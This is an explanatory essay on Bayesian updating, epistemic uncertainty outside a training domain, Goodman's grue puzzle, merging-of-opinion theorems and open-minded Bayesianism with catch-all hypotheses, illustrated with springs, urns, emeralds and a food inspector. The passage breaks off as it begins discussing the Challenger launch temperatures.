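# Bayesian learning from sparse evidence, and why learned hypotheses fail outside the training domain

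## Prior, evidence and the training domain

Bayesian learning is a method for revising beliefs by the rules of probability. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each one a probability, and changes those probabilities as observations come in. The arithmetic is the same whether the learner is a person, a committee or a computer program. Statisticians use the method to estimate quantities from samples, cognitive scientists compare human judgement with it, and many philosophers treat it as the standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a person's opinion.

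A learner's training domain is the range of situations its data came from, such as certain objects, temperatures and years. Prediction is called interpolation inside that range and extrapolation outside it, and in machine learning, situations outside the range are usually called "out-of-distribution". Suppose someone hangs loads of up to one kilogram on a steel spring and measures how far it stretches. After a few dozen readings, she can predict the stretch under 600 grams very well. But even if she has been right about every load so far, she may have no grounds for predicting the stretch under five kilograms, because the spring may go on stretching in proportion or the metal may give way. NASA and its contractor faced a similar question when they decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger in colder weather than on any earlier flight.

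### Bayes' rule in odds

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a rule that assigns probabilities to outcomes for every input, including inputs that nobody has observed. For the spring, the input is the load and the outcome is the stretch, and a hypothesis covers five kilograms whether or not anyone has hung five kilograms. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before the data, and a likelihood, which is the probability that it gives to the data actually observed. Its posterior is its probability after the data, and Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood. For a comparison of two hypotheses there is a short version in odds, as in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*:

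P(H1)/P(H2) × P(E | H1)/P(E | H2) = P(H1 | E)/P(H2 | E)

Here P(E | H1) is the probability of the evidence E if H1 is true. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

Perfors gives a small example in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*. Bag A holds four jellybeans, one black, one red and two yellow. Bag B holds two, both yellow. A friend with no preference between the bags picks one out of sight and draws a yellow bean. The prior odds are 1 to 1. A yellow bean has probability 1 if the bag is B and 1/2 if it is A, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the posterior odds are 2 to 1 for B, a probability of about 67%. If the friend puts the bean back, mixes, and draws yellow twice more in the same way, each draw doubles the odds again, bringing them to 8 to 1, or about 89%. A single black bean would reduce the probability of B to zero.

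Bag B becomes more probable because it could have produced only yellow, whereas bag A could have produced three colours. Perfors describes this as a kind of automatic Ockham's razor, in which, among hypotheses that allow the data, those with more specific predictions become relatively more probable as the data accumulate.

The forecast for the next bean is the average of the forecasts under each hypothesis, weighted by the posterior. Statisticians call this the predictive distribution. After one yellow draw, the chance that the next bean is yellow is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, or about 83%. Someone who used only the more probable hypothesis would put it at 100%.

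### Too few observations

A learner can be ignorant simply because it has seen very little. The standard illustration is an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls, from which someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. There is now a hypothesis for every proportion between 0 and 1. Bayes and, after him, Pierre-Simon Laplace spread the prior evenly over all of them. If s of the first n draws are white, the posterior for a proportion θ is proportional to θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s), and the average of θ under that posterior is the probability that the next ball is white:

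(s + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats the learner as if it had seen one white ball and one black ball before the first draw. The rule gives a probability of 3/4 that the next ball is white after 2 white balls in 2 draws, and 201/202, or 0.995, after 200 in 200. The observed frequency of white is 100% in both cases, but after only two draws the learner should still allow one chance in four of black.

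The 3/4 depends on the even prior as well as the draws. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives a more general rule from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. For two colours, the probability that the next ball is white after s white draws in n is (s + k)/(n + 2k), where k can be any positive number. Laplace's rule has k = 1. A learner with k = 10 starts out fairly sure that the urn holds about as many white balls as black, and after 2 white draws in 2 it gives white a probability of only 0.55, against Laplace's 0.75. After 200 white draws in 200, the probabilities are 0.955 with k = 10 and 0.995 with Laplace's rule. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write that the posterior is most sensitive to the prior in small samples, and that the prior's influence fades with enough data, provided that the learner's model is sound.

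Some priors, however, keep their influence no matter how much evidence arrives. Laplace defended his choice by the Principle of Indifference, under which a learner with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them all the same probability. Henderson reports the old objection that there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities, and that different divisions lead to conflicting probabilities. In the urn example, a learner who spreads the prior evenly over proportions gives the next draw a 0.995 probability of being white after 200 white draws. A learner who spreads it evenly over every possible sequence of colours still gives a probability of 1/2, even after 200,000 white draws, because each sequence so far has exactly one continuation in white and one in black. Both learners obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*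 likewise shows that whether a hundred black ravens without an exception should raise anyone's confidence that the next one will be black depends on the details of the prior. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want a further rule against bias, and the Principle of Indifference is their disputed candidate.

### No observations from the domain in question

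More draws remove the first kind of ignorance, provided the learner's prior lets it learn at all. They don't help a learner that has plenty of data but keeps drawing from outside the range where it must predict. For example, a learner might have 200 readings from the spring at loads between 100 grams and one kilogram, all within a millimetre or so of the stretch given by a rate of ten centimetres per kilogram. On the straight-line hypothesis, the spring stretches at that rate under any load, so five kilograms stretch it by 50 centimetres. On the yielding hypothesis, it stretches at that rate only up to two kilograms, after which the metal gives, and five kilograms stretch it by 90 centimetres.

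Below one kilogram the two hypotheses assign the same probabilities. The likelihood ratio of each reading is therefore exactly 1, and so is the product of 200 such ratios, or of 20,000. Whatever odds the learner gave the two hypotheses at the start, it still has. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats this preservation of ratios as the essence of Bayesian updating, since evidence that cannot tell two possibilities apart should favour neither. Ockham's razor, in the automatic form that helped bag B, does not help here either, because it works through the likelihoods. (Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds turns on a pair of hypotheses with the same property.)

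Careless use of the rule of succession would hide all this. After the straight line has succeeded in 200 trials out of 200, the rule gives it a probability of 0.995 of succeeding in the next, whatever the load, because the formula does not take load into account. The rule assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations, past and future, does not affect their probability, so any one of them could stand in for any other. Henderson suggests that this is a natural way to make precise the idea that the future resembles the past. But anyone who suspects that the spring might yield does not regard a reading at five kilograms as interchangeable with readings below one. With no trials at that load, n is 0 and the formula returns the prior probability, 1/2.

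The difference between the two loads also shows up in what kind of uncertainty the forecast contains. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that remains once that is known, such as the next draw from an urn in which exactly 60% of the balls are white. Haußmann and colleagues write the variance of a forecast as the sum of two terms. The aleatoric term is the scatter that each hypothesis expects around its own prediction, averaged over the posterior, and the epistemic term is the variance between the hypotheses' predictions. Suppose that readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres and that the learner holds the two hypotheses equally probable:

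- At 600 grams both predict 6 centimetres. The epistemic term is zero, and only the scatter is left.
- At five kilograms the predictions are 50 and 90. The average is 70, a length that neither hypothesis predicts, and the epistemic standard deviation is 20 centimetres, two hundred times the scatter.

If only the prior changed, to odds of nine to one for the straight line, the average at five kilograms would be 54 and the epistemic standard deviation 12. The same paper notes that more data from the original domain do not remove this kind of uncertainty, and that the usual remedies are new data, recalibration or explicit knowledge of the new domain. One reading at five kilograms would be enough to decide between these two hypotheses.

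The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is not completely fixed. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random for a learner that ignores the die's exact motion but would be predictable for one that could track it. Under the standard theory, quantum events are random for every learner.

When a learner leaves its training domain, the inputs can change, or the relation between input and answer can change. If heavier loads start to arrive but the spring stays the same, only the inputs have changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. This would not harm a learner that had learned the whole relation, but ours has learned it only for loads up to one kilogram. If somebody replaces the spring with a stiffer one, the relation itself changes, and even the forecast for 600 grams is wrong.

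### What the learner brings to the data

Experience with other springs would help her choose between the hypotheses, and so would a table of the strengths of steels. But these too are records of past cases. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that no observation can justify the step from observed cases to unobserved ones without circularity. Past experience, he wrote, informs us of "those precise objects only, and that precise period of time" that it covered. Extending it requires the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume thought only two kinds of argument could supply that premise. Reason alone cannot prove it, because its opposite is not contradictory. Anyone can conceive of a thing that falls from the clouds and resembles snow but tastes of salt. An argument from experience, that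 nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, assumes the premise it is meant to prove. Hume did not think that people should therefore stop learning from experience, whose authority only "a fool or madman" would dispute, but he thought that they extend it to new cases by habit rather than by reasoning.

Bayes' rule does not close the gap, because the calculation needs a prior. Henderson describes a modest reading of the Bayesian method, due to the philosopher Colin Howson among others, on which it works like logic. A learner can use it to work out what follows from its assumptions and observations, but must supply the assumptions itself. That reading seems right for the spring. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. Examples are a preference for straight lines and a metallurgist's expectation that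 steel yields. These two biases lead to different predictions at five kilograms, and the 200 readings are equally compatible with both. The metallurgist's bias is better because evidence about steel from outside this data set supports it. Hume's question applies to that evidence too, though in practice most people would accept it without pursuing the question further.

A learner's set of hypotheses biases it more strongly than its prior does. Perfors argues that every learner, human or machine, has a built-in space of hypotheses it can represent. She compares such a learner to a typewriter with English keys and endless paper, which could in principle produce *The Tempest* but never a poem in Russian. Within that space, she distinguishes the hypotheses the learner is weighing from those it could form but has not yet formed. Bayes' rule distributes probability only over the hypotheses being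 weighed, so their posteriors add up to 1 even if all of them are false. Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers.

If a learner considers only one hypothesis, the straight line, its forecast at five kilograms is 50 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and zero epistemic uncertainty. If the spring yields, realizability has failed, but the learner could not have detected this from any of the 200 readings, because the false hypothesis fits them perfectly. In the urn example, by contrast, a learner that considered only proportions of white balls below one half would soon notice that 200 white draws in a row were extremely improbable under every hypothesis it had.

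Such a learner can still look very reliable when tested inside its training domain. A learner is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Suppose the straight-line learner gives a 95% range for the reading at each load. In a test on a thousand new loads below one kilogram, about 950 readings fall inside their ranges, so the learner is well calibrated there. At five kilograms, on a spring that yields under that load, none do. Haußmann and colleagues warn that most methods for measuring uncertainty are calibrated only on the assumption that new cases come independently from the same distribution as the old ones, so whether a method reports extra uncertainty outside its domain depends on the method.

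What the learner should do about five kilograms depends on the forecast, whether it can abstain, and whether an error would be irreversible. Abstention means declining to answer or act, and the resulting loss is known and usually small. An irreversible error is one that no later learning or gain can make good. If a museum wants to hang a five-kilogram glass lamp from the spring, 70 centimetres above a stone floor, a learner with even odds on the two hypotheses gives the lamp about one chance in two of hitting the floor. Leaving the lamp in its crate while somebody tests the spring with a sandbag would delay the museum by an afternoon.

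## Goodman's emeralds and hypotheses that the data cannot separate

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave his puzzle about emeralds its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The puzzle uses a future date t, say 1 January 2036. An object is "grue" if somebody observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and because all of them were examined before t, they are all grue as well. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but the first predicts that an emerald first observed after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

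The second hypothesis divides emeralds into those that people see before t and those that they don't, and gives the second group a different colour. No emerald has to change colour for this to be true. A stone that a jeweller examined in 2020 is green and stays green. Goodman agreed that the hypothesis is strange, but he wanted to know what makes it strange, given that the observations support both hypotheses equally well.

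### The sum for green and grue

Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 99% that all emeralds are green and 1% that all are grue, so that the prior odds are 99 to 1. Both hypotheses give any emerald seen before t a probability of 1 of being green. Each observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1:

99/1 × 1/1 × 1/1 × … × 1/1 = 99/1

After a million emeralds, the learner still gives the first one after t a 99% chance of being green, and that figure comes entirely from the prior. A learner who started with odds of 1 to 99 in favor of green, saw the same emeralds and made the same correct forecasts would give it a 1% chance.

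Adding a third hypothesis lets the observations change the forecast for emeralds seen after t. Suppose the learner gives a prior of 50% to the hypothesis that each emerald is green or blue at random, with equal chances, and divides the other 50% between green and grue in the same ratio of 99 to 1. Ten green emeralds have a probability of 1/1,024 on the random hypothesis and 1 on the other two. After seeing them, the learner's probability that an emerald seen after t will be green rises from 74.5% to about 99%. But the probability of "all emeralds are grue" also rises, from 0.5% to almost 1%, the same factor by which "all emeralds are green" rises. As more green emeralds are seen, the forecast for stones seen before t approaches 100%, while the forecast for stones seen after t never exceeds 99%.

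### Two regions and a hidden bit

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gets the same result as grue without using an artificial word. Inputs come from two regions, 0 and 1. A fair coin flip fixes a hidden bit J. In region 0, every label is a fresh fair coin flip, whatever J is. In region 1, the label equals J. The learner gets data only from region 0 and has to predict a label in region 1.

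Young measures uncertainty by entropy. For a question with two answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, log 2, when p is 1/2. (With natural logarithms log 2 is about 0.693, which is the same amount as one bit.) The argument then takes five steps:

1. Before any data, J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label in region 1 is J, so the uncertainty about it is log 2.
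2. A label from region 0 has probability 1/2 if J is 0 and 1/2 if J is 1. A sample of n such labels has probability (1/2)^n either way.
3. The likelihood ratio is 1 for every sample, so the posterior for J stays at 1/2 and the uncertainty stays at log 2, whatever n is.
4. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because anyone who knew J would predict the label with certainty.
5. A single label from region 1 reveals J. The posterior goes to 0 or 1, and the uncertainty to zero.

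The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty in machine learning is the mutual information between J and the answer, which is how much knowing J would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Here knowing J would reduce that uncertainty from log 2 to 0, so the mutual information is log 2 for every n.

In practice a data set may contain a few observations from the other region. Let a share h of the inputs come from region 1, independently at each draw. The chance that a sample of n contains none of them is (1 − h)^n. In that case the uncertainty is still log 2, and in every other case it is zero, so the expected uncertainty is

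log 2 × (1 − h)^n

With h = 0.001 and n = 500, about 61% of the original uncertainty remains. The learner needs about 4,600 observations to reduce it to 1%, whereas one observation deliberately taken from region 1 would remove all of it. Young proves bounds of the same form for a noisy version, in which labels in region 1 usually but not always match J, and concludes that a sample of n observations removes almost none of the uncertainty unless the share from region 1 is at least about 1/n.

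This creates a problem for a common definition of epistemic uncertainty, which Young quotes from Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal: "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". The standard measure classes all the uncertainty in Young's example as epistemic, but none of it fits the definition if "enough data" means more data of the same kind. Young proves that no classification can respect both the measure and that reading of the definition. Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "enough data" covers data from anywhere, but points out that many working systems assume the narrower reading. Some respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data, and at least one widely used estimator has a formula in which the uncertainty must shrink as the sample grows. Young credits earlier writers with noticing that the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility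 are separate matters, and claims only the proofs.

Young's solution is to specify which data one means, and this divides uncertainty into an aleatoric part and two epistemic parts. Sample-reducible uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source, while mechanism-reducible uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source. The forecast for the spring at five kilograms has all three. Readings scatter by 0.1 centimetres, which is aleatoric. If the learner has measured the stretch only at one kilogram, then after n readings its estimate of the rate is off by about 0.1/√n centimetres per kilogram, which becomes 0.5/√n centimetres at five kilograms. This error is sample-reducible, and going from 25 readings to 2,500 cuts it from 0.1 centimetres to 0.01. The 20 centimetres of uncertainty that come from not knowing whether the metal yields are mechanism-reducible, so more readings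 at one kilogram don't reduce them.

More of the same data can even increase the epistemic term. In Young's example, J and the answer are two independent coin flips, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, knowing J would not help predict the answer, but afterwards J determines it. The total uncertainty is log 2 both times, but the sensor reading has turned all of it from aleatoric into epistemic. Young finds a small effect like this in a continuous version of the two regions, where the epistemic term rises from 0.0115 with two observations to 0.0145 with 32. But new data cannot raise the expected total, so if the epistemic term goes up, the aleatoric term must go down by at least as much.

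Tests of calibration do not detect the problem. Over many problems of this type, a learner that always gives the label in region 1 a 50% chance of being 1 is right about the frequency, so it is perfectly calibrated, and it knows nothing about any particular case. (Young also has theorems on why disagreement among separately trained networks is a poor measure of this uncertainty, which matter for the image classifiers discussed later.)

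### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The general Bayesian answer to the complaint that conclusions depend on the prior is that the prior stops mattering with enough evidence. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) presents theorems about the merging of opinions as a reply to this charge of arbitrariness. The theorems are correct, but they apply to the emeralds only if the example meets their conditions.

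David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the most famous of them in 1962. Let P be the learner's probabilities over infinite sequences of observations, and Q the true probabilities. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that the learner gives a positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. Then, with true probability 1, the largest disagreement between P and Q about any event A still to come shrinks to nothing:

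sup over A of |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)| → 0

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) explain in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that a learner satisfies the condition if the true hypothesis is on its list with a prior above zero. Its probabilities then contain "a grain of the truth". The theorem also implies that if two people give positive probability to the same events, each expects their opinions to merge.

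Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published a theorem in 1982 about hypotheses stated in a formal language rich enough for arithmetic. Its core is a result that *Learning Probabilities* (2019) calls Lévy's 0-1 law. As evidence comes in, the probability of a claim almost surely goes to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false, where "almost surely" means with probability 1 according to the learner's own prior. The theorem requires the prior to be countably additive, meaning that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. It also requires the evidence to separate the possible worlds, meaning that for any two of them some observation in the sequence would come out differently.

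Young's learner fails the separation condition because observations in region 0 do not depend on J, so the theorem does not apply to claims about J. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem does apply, but only to the sequence the learner observes. It guarantees good forecasts of coin flips in region 0, but the learner could already forecast those well from the start. Sterkenburg and de Heide explain in a footnote that learning to predict is different from finding the true hypothesis, which is impossible when two hypotheses give the same predictions from some point on.

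Emeralds are a better case for the theorems, since people will presumably go on looking at them after t. The two learners with prior odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 each give the other's favourite hypothesis some probability, so the conditions hold and their opinions must merge. Before t, they agree about every emerald due to appear before t. Their predictions for the first emerald after t differ by 98 percentage points, and the gap stays the same until somebody looks at that emerald. Then the probability of one hypothesis drops to zero, and they agree about everything from then on. This satisfies the theorems, but one learner was badly wrong on the one occasion when they needed to know the colour.

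The learner does a little better if it does not fix the date in advance. Suppose it gives a prior of 1/2 to "green for ever" and spreads the other half over all the places where the colour might switch to blue, with 1/4 for a switch at the first emerald, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. Every green emerald refutes one of these switch hypotheses. After ten, the odds on "green for ever" against all the remaining switches together have risen from even to 1,024 to 1. But the odds on "green for ever" against a switch at the eleventh emerald in particular are still 2,048 to 1, as they were at the beginning. The learner gains confidence only because its prior had already made late switches improbable. Any countably additive prior must eventually make late switches improbable, but there is no limit on how late this happens. Without countable additivity, a learner could spread the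 half evenly over infinitely many places, so that each gets zero, and would then give "green for ever" even odds however many green emeralds it saw.

Some critics have called Bayesians immodest for being certain that they will reach the truth. Huttegger, a philosopher who defends them, replies that we should expect at least this much of anyone who learns from experience, since in the limit they have all the observations. That seems a good defence of the convergence theorems. It also explains why the theorems don't help us predict the colour of the first emerald after t, since the evidence that produces convergence includes that emerald.

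### Reasons for preferring green

If neither the data nor the long run favours green over grue, the preference has to come from the prior, and the replies to Goodman are in effect proposals about where a good prior comes from. Goodman's own proposal was entrenchment, the view that predictions should use the predicates that people have more often projected from observed to unobserved cases. People have done this countless times with "green" and never with "grue". He thought that rules of induction, like rules of deduction, are justified by fitting the practice of people who reason well, and he meant entrenchment as a description of that practice, not as a refutation of Hume.

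Entrenchment is quite plausible as a description, but it is a weak reason to expect a green stone after t, because all the successful uses of "green" took place before t. If a tribe had been projecting "grue" for the same two thousand years, its record would be just as good. Entrenchment reflects which predictions people made, and the record of which predictions came true does not distinguish between the two words.

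The definition of "grue" mentions a date and that of "green" does not, but Goodman showed that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things observed before t and to green things not observed before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, and would find "green" contrived. Richard Swinburne replied that the definitions are symmetrical but people apply the words differently. Anyone can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, whereas to tell whether it is grue one must also know whether the observation comes before t. This difference breaks the symmetry and explains why "green" is more convenient, but using it to justify predictions requires the further assumption that nature's regularities follow the properties people can recognise without knowing the date. Willard Van Orman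 Quine suggested that evolution might have fitted our sense of similarity to the world, since animals that generalised badly tended to die, but all of that selection also happened before t.

The most developed proposal is to prefer simple hypotheses. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, describes the plainest version, learning by enumeration. The learner lists the hypotheses from simplest to most complex and, at each stage, predicts with the first one that fits the data so far. If the true hypothesis is on the list, only finitely many false ones come before it, and the data refute each of them in turn, so from some point on every prediction is right. A Bayesian learner with a positive prior on every hypothesis also succeeds, and its confidence grows.

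Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, turned the preference for simplicity into a prior in the 1960s. Write each hypothesis as a computer program and give it a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. "All grue" needs extra bits for the date and the second colour. If it needs seven, the prior odds for green are 2^7 to 1, or 128 to 1. Solomonoff then proved a bound on the learner's errors. Let p_n be the learner's probability that the nth observation is a 1, and q_n the true probability, and suppose some program can compute the true probabilities. Then

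expected sum over all n of (p_n − q_n)² ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K

where K now belongs to the truth. The sum runs over an infinite number of forecasts, yet if the shortest program is 20 bits long it cannot exceed 7.

It is easy to see why a bound exists when the true hypothesis is deterministic. Each time the learner gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the true hypothesis's posterior probability. If that probability starts at 2^−20, it can double at most 20 times before it reaches 1, so the learner makes at most 20 such forecasts, however many outcomes it predicts.

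This is a strong result, but it limits only the number of bad forecasts, not when they happen or how much harm they do. If all emeralds are grue, Solomonoff's learner makes one of its bad forecasts at t, which is consistent with the bound. The bound also does not apply to a learner that keeps sampling region 0 and then has to answer a single question about region 1.

Which hypothesis is simpler also depends on the programming language. A standard theorem shows that, for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same hypothesis differ by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters over an infinite sequence, but it can decide the single forecast at t. Only seven bits favoured green, and in a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "all green" could be the hypothesis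 that needs seven extra bits. Most people would call such a language unnatural, but rejecting it for that reason assumes the preference that simplicity was supposed to justify.

No program can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. Belot shows that learning by enumeration is also more limited for learners that are themselves computer programs, because some patterns that a computable learner can master cannot be learned by any computable learner that works by enumeration. Computable Bayesian learners can predict as successfully as any computable rival, but in general they cannot also become highly confident of their predictions, or use priors that contain all their background knowledge.

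John Norton, a philosopher of science, denies that any general rule does the job. In his "material theory of induction", particular facts license particular inferences. A few samples of bismuth that melt at 271°C are good grounds for thinking that all bismuth does, because bismuth is a chemical element and samples of an element generally share a melting point. A few samples of wax that melt at 91°C are no such grounds, because "wax" covers many mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, and the difference between them lies entirely in the chemistry. For emeralds, the relevant fact is that they are crystals of beryl which traces of chromium or vanadium turn green by absorbing other colours of light, and nothing in that process depends on when somebody first looks. (Jewellers call blue beryl aquamarine, so the puzzle needs "emerald" to mean a crystal of a certain composition, whatever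 its colour.)

Chemists established the facts about chromium from samples they examined before t, so an opponent can propose that chromium, too, behaves differently in crystals first seen afterwards. Norton answers that the facts of different sciences support one another and need no universal principle underneath. Whether that ends the regress or only makes it longer is still in dispute, and it is probably incomplete as an answer to Hume. But it looks like better advice than simplicity for choosing a prior. For the spring, a simplicity prior favours the straight line, whereas on Norton's approach the learner should ask the metallurgist, and so has something to check.

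David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem of 1996 shows that every learning method has the same average error on inputs outside the training data, if all possible relations between inputs and answers are given equal weight. This can seem to prove that no prior is better than another, which would make choosing between them pointless. For example, a learner has seen seven of ten emeralds, all green. The other three can each be green or blue, which gives eight possible combinations. If the learner predicts green for all three, it gets an average of 1.5 right over the eight combinations. It gets the same average if it predicts blue for all three, as a believer in grue might, or tosses a coin for each.

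The theorem depends on the equal weights, which amount to the first section's prior that spread probability evenly over every sequence of colours. Under that prior, nothing could be learned from 200,000 white balls. The usual reply to Wolpert is that real problems do not come from such a distribution. Almost all possible data sets are noise, in that fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be compressed by ten bits or more. But a photograph of a street can be compressed by millions of bits, because neighbouring points tend to have similar colours. Learners whose priors favour structure therefore do better on real problems.

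That seems right, and it is enough to reject the idea that all learning methods are equally good in practice. But although the world's structure rules out random emerald colours, it doesn't help us choose between "all green" and "all grue". Both are extremely regular, and either would let someone describe a million stones in a sentence. The claim that real problems are structured is also a generalisation from the problems people have met so far.

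### When the true hypothesis is not on the list

Realizability held in all these cases. Without it, more data can make a Bayesian learner more confident in a false hypothesis. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* discusses an agent who watches repeated tosses of a fair coin but believes from the start that it must be biased toward heads or tails. Suppose the agent's two hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, that difference is typically about 100 in either direction, which gives odds of around 4 × 10^17 to 1 for the favored hypothesis. In about nine out of ten such runs, the agent ends up favoring one of the two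 false hypotheses by more than 100 to 1.

Here the bad fit can at least be detected, since some 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses is about twenty standard deviations from what either hypothesis predicts. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, so the agent has to notice the bad fit in some other way, and then it needs some probability to assign to a new hypothesis. Romanovskiy (2022) explains in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* that the standard method leaves none, because the probabilities of the listed hypotheses already add up to 1. A new hypothesis therefore gets a probability of 0 and stays at 0 whatever the evidence. A strict Bayesian physicist of the nineteenth century would have had to give general relativity a probability of zero when it appeared and could never have raised it.

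In 1970, Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to represent every hypothesis nobody has thought of yet. When someone proposes a new theory, the learner moves some of the catch-all's probability to it, which John Earman later called shaving off. A learner can calculate how probable the data are if the coin is fair, but can't calculate this likelihood for the catch-all, because the catch-all doesn't specify what is true. Shimony therefore recommended giving it no numerical prior, and Romanovskiy argues that it should have neither a prior nor a likelihood. Romanovskiy also thinks that the arguments for always including a catch-all fail, and that learners may therefore use one but aren't rationally required to.

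Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, developed the idea into a system they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella with a paper strip. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five strips turn positive, which has a probability of 10^−10 for a clean kitchen and 0.00032 for a dirty one. If the two were equally probable beforehand, she should now give a clean kitchen a probability of only about 3 in 10 million. But the result was very improbable even for a dirty kitchen, and it occurs to her that the strips themselves may be contaminated, in which case all five were bound to turn positive.

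Wenmackers and Romeijn consider two ways of handling the catch-all. In the "vocal" version it has a prior and a likelihood, but neither is given a value. The posteriors then contain unknown terms, though the ratios between listed hypotheses do not. In the "silent" version every probability is conditional on the truth being on the current list, so the catch-all is left out of the calculations. They recommend a hybrid. The inspector works silently until a new hypothesis comes up, then gives it part of the catch-all's prior and recalculates as if she had thought of it at the start. With equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen, and the ratio between the dirty kitchen and the clean one is unchanged. Evidence she collected before she thought of the theory has confirmed it, which seems to be how sensible people reason.

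Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether this more flexible learner still converges on the truth once the true hypothesis is on its list. It does if only a finite number of new hypotheses are added, because after the last one it is an ordinary Bayesian learner. If new hypotheses keep being added, it may not. The silent version doesn't limit how much probability a new hypothesis receives, so a succession of bad ones can distort the forecasts indefinitely. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that the hybrid can fail too, even though its new hypotheses must all share the catch-all's probability, and even on the favourable assumption that this probability is a definite amount.

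Their counterexample uses hypotheses that somebody tailors to the data after seeing them. Suppose a coin is fair, and the learner gives "fair" a prior of 1/2 and the catch-all the other half. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 20 results and has a 90% chance of heads on the next toss. The learner gives this hypothesis a prior of 1/4. Its likelihood on the past tosses is 1, and the fair coin's is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million, so the posterior odds are more than 500,000 to 1 for the new hypothesis, and the learner forecasts heads at about 90%. Later tosses will count against this hypothesis if it continues to favour heads, but by then someone can have proposed another, with a prior of 1/8 and a perfect fit to the longer record. The prior halves with each new hypothesis, while the fair coin's likelihood halves with every toss, so each new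 hypothesis will dominate if it is proposed after enough tosses. The forecasts therefore go wrong infinitely often, although the true hypothesis was among the learner's hypotheses from the start. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns hypotheses and priors that the learner fixes before seeing the data.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's "forward-looking" version fixes this by preventing new hypotheses from gaining probability by fitting old data. New hypotheses still draw their priors from a limited reserve, but the likelihood each one receives for past observations is the probability that the learner itself had assigned to them. The tailored hypothesis then gets a likelihood of (1/2)^20, the same as the fair coin, so its odds against the fair coin stay at 1 to 2 and can improve only through its predictions of tosses not yet observed. With this change, Sterkenburg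 and de Heide recover a convergence guarantee. Under any fixed rule for which hypotheses are added after which data, and with what probability, the learner's forecasts almost surely approach the true probabilities once the true hypothesis has been added.

The drawback is that the food inspector can no longer reason as she did. She got her five positive strips before she thought of contamination, so they don't count as evidence for it, and with equal priors the new hypothesis has a probability of only one in three. Each further positive strip multiplies its odds against a dirty kitchen by five. She would have to order three more dishes to reach odds of about 60 to 1, whereas in Wenmackers and Romeijn's version she had odds of 3,125 to 1 after the first five.

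## The Challenger launch and extrapolation from 23 flights

Unlike the food inspector, who could order more dishes before deciding, the people who discussed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on the evening of 27 January 1986 could get no new evidence without postponing it. The forecast for launch time the next morning was 31°F, just below freezing. They had records from 23 earlier flights, with temperatures of 53°F to 81°F at the joints of the booster rockets. The forecast was 22 degrees below the coldest of these flights, and the flights covered a range of only 28 degrees.

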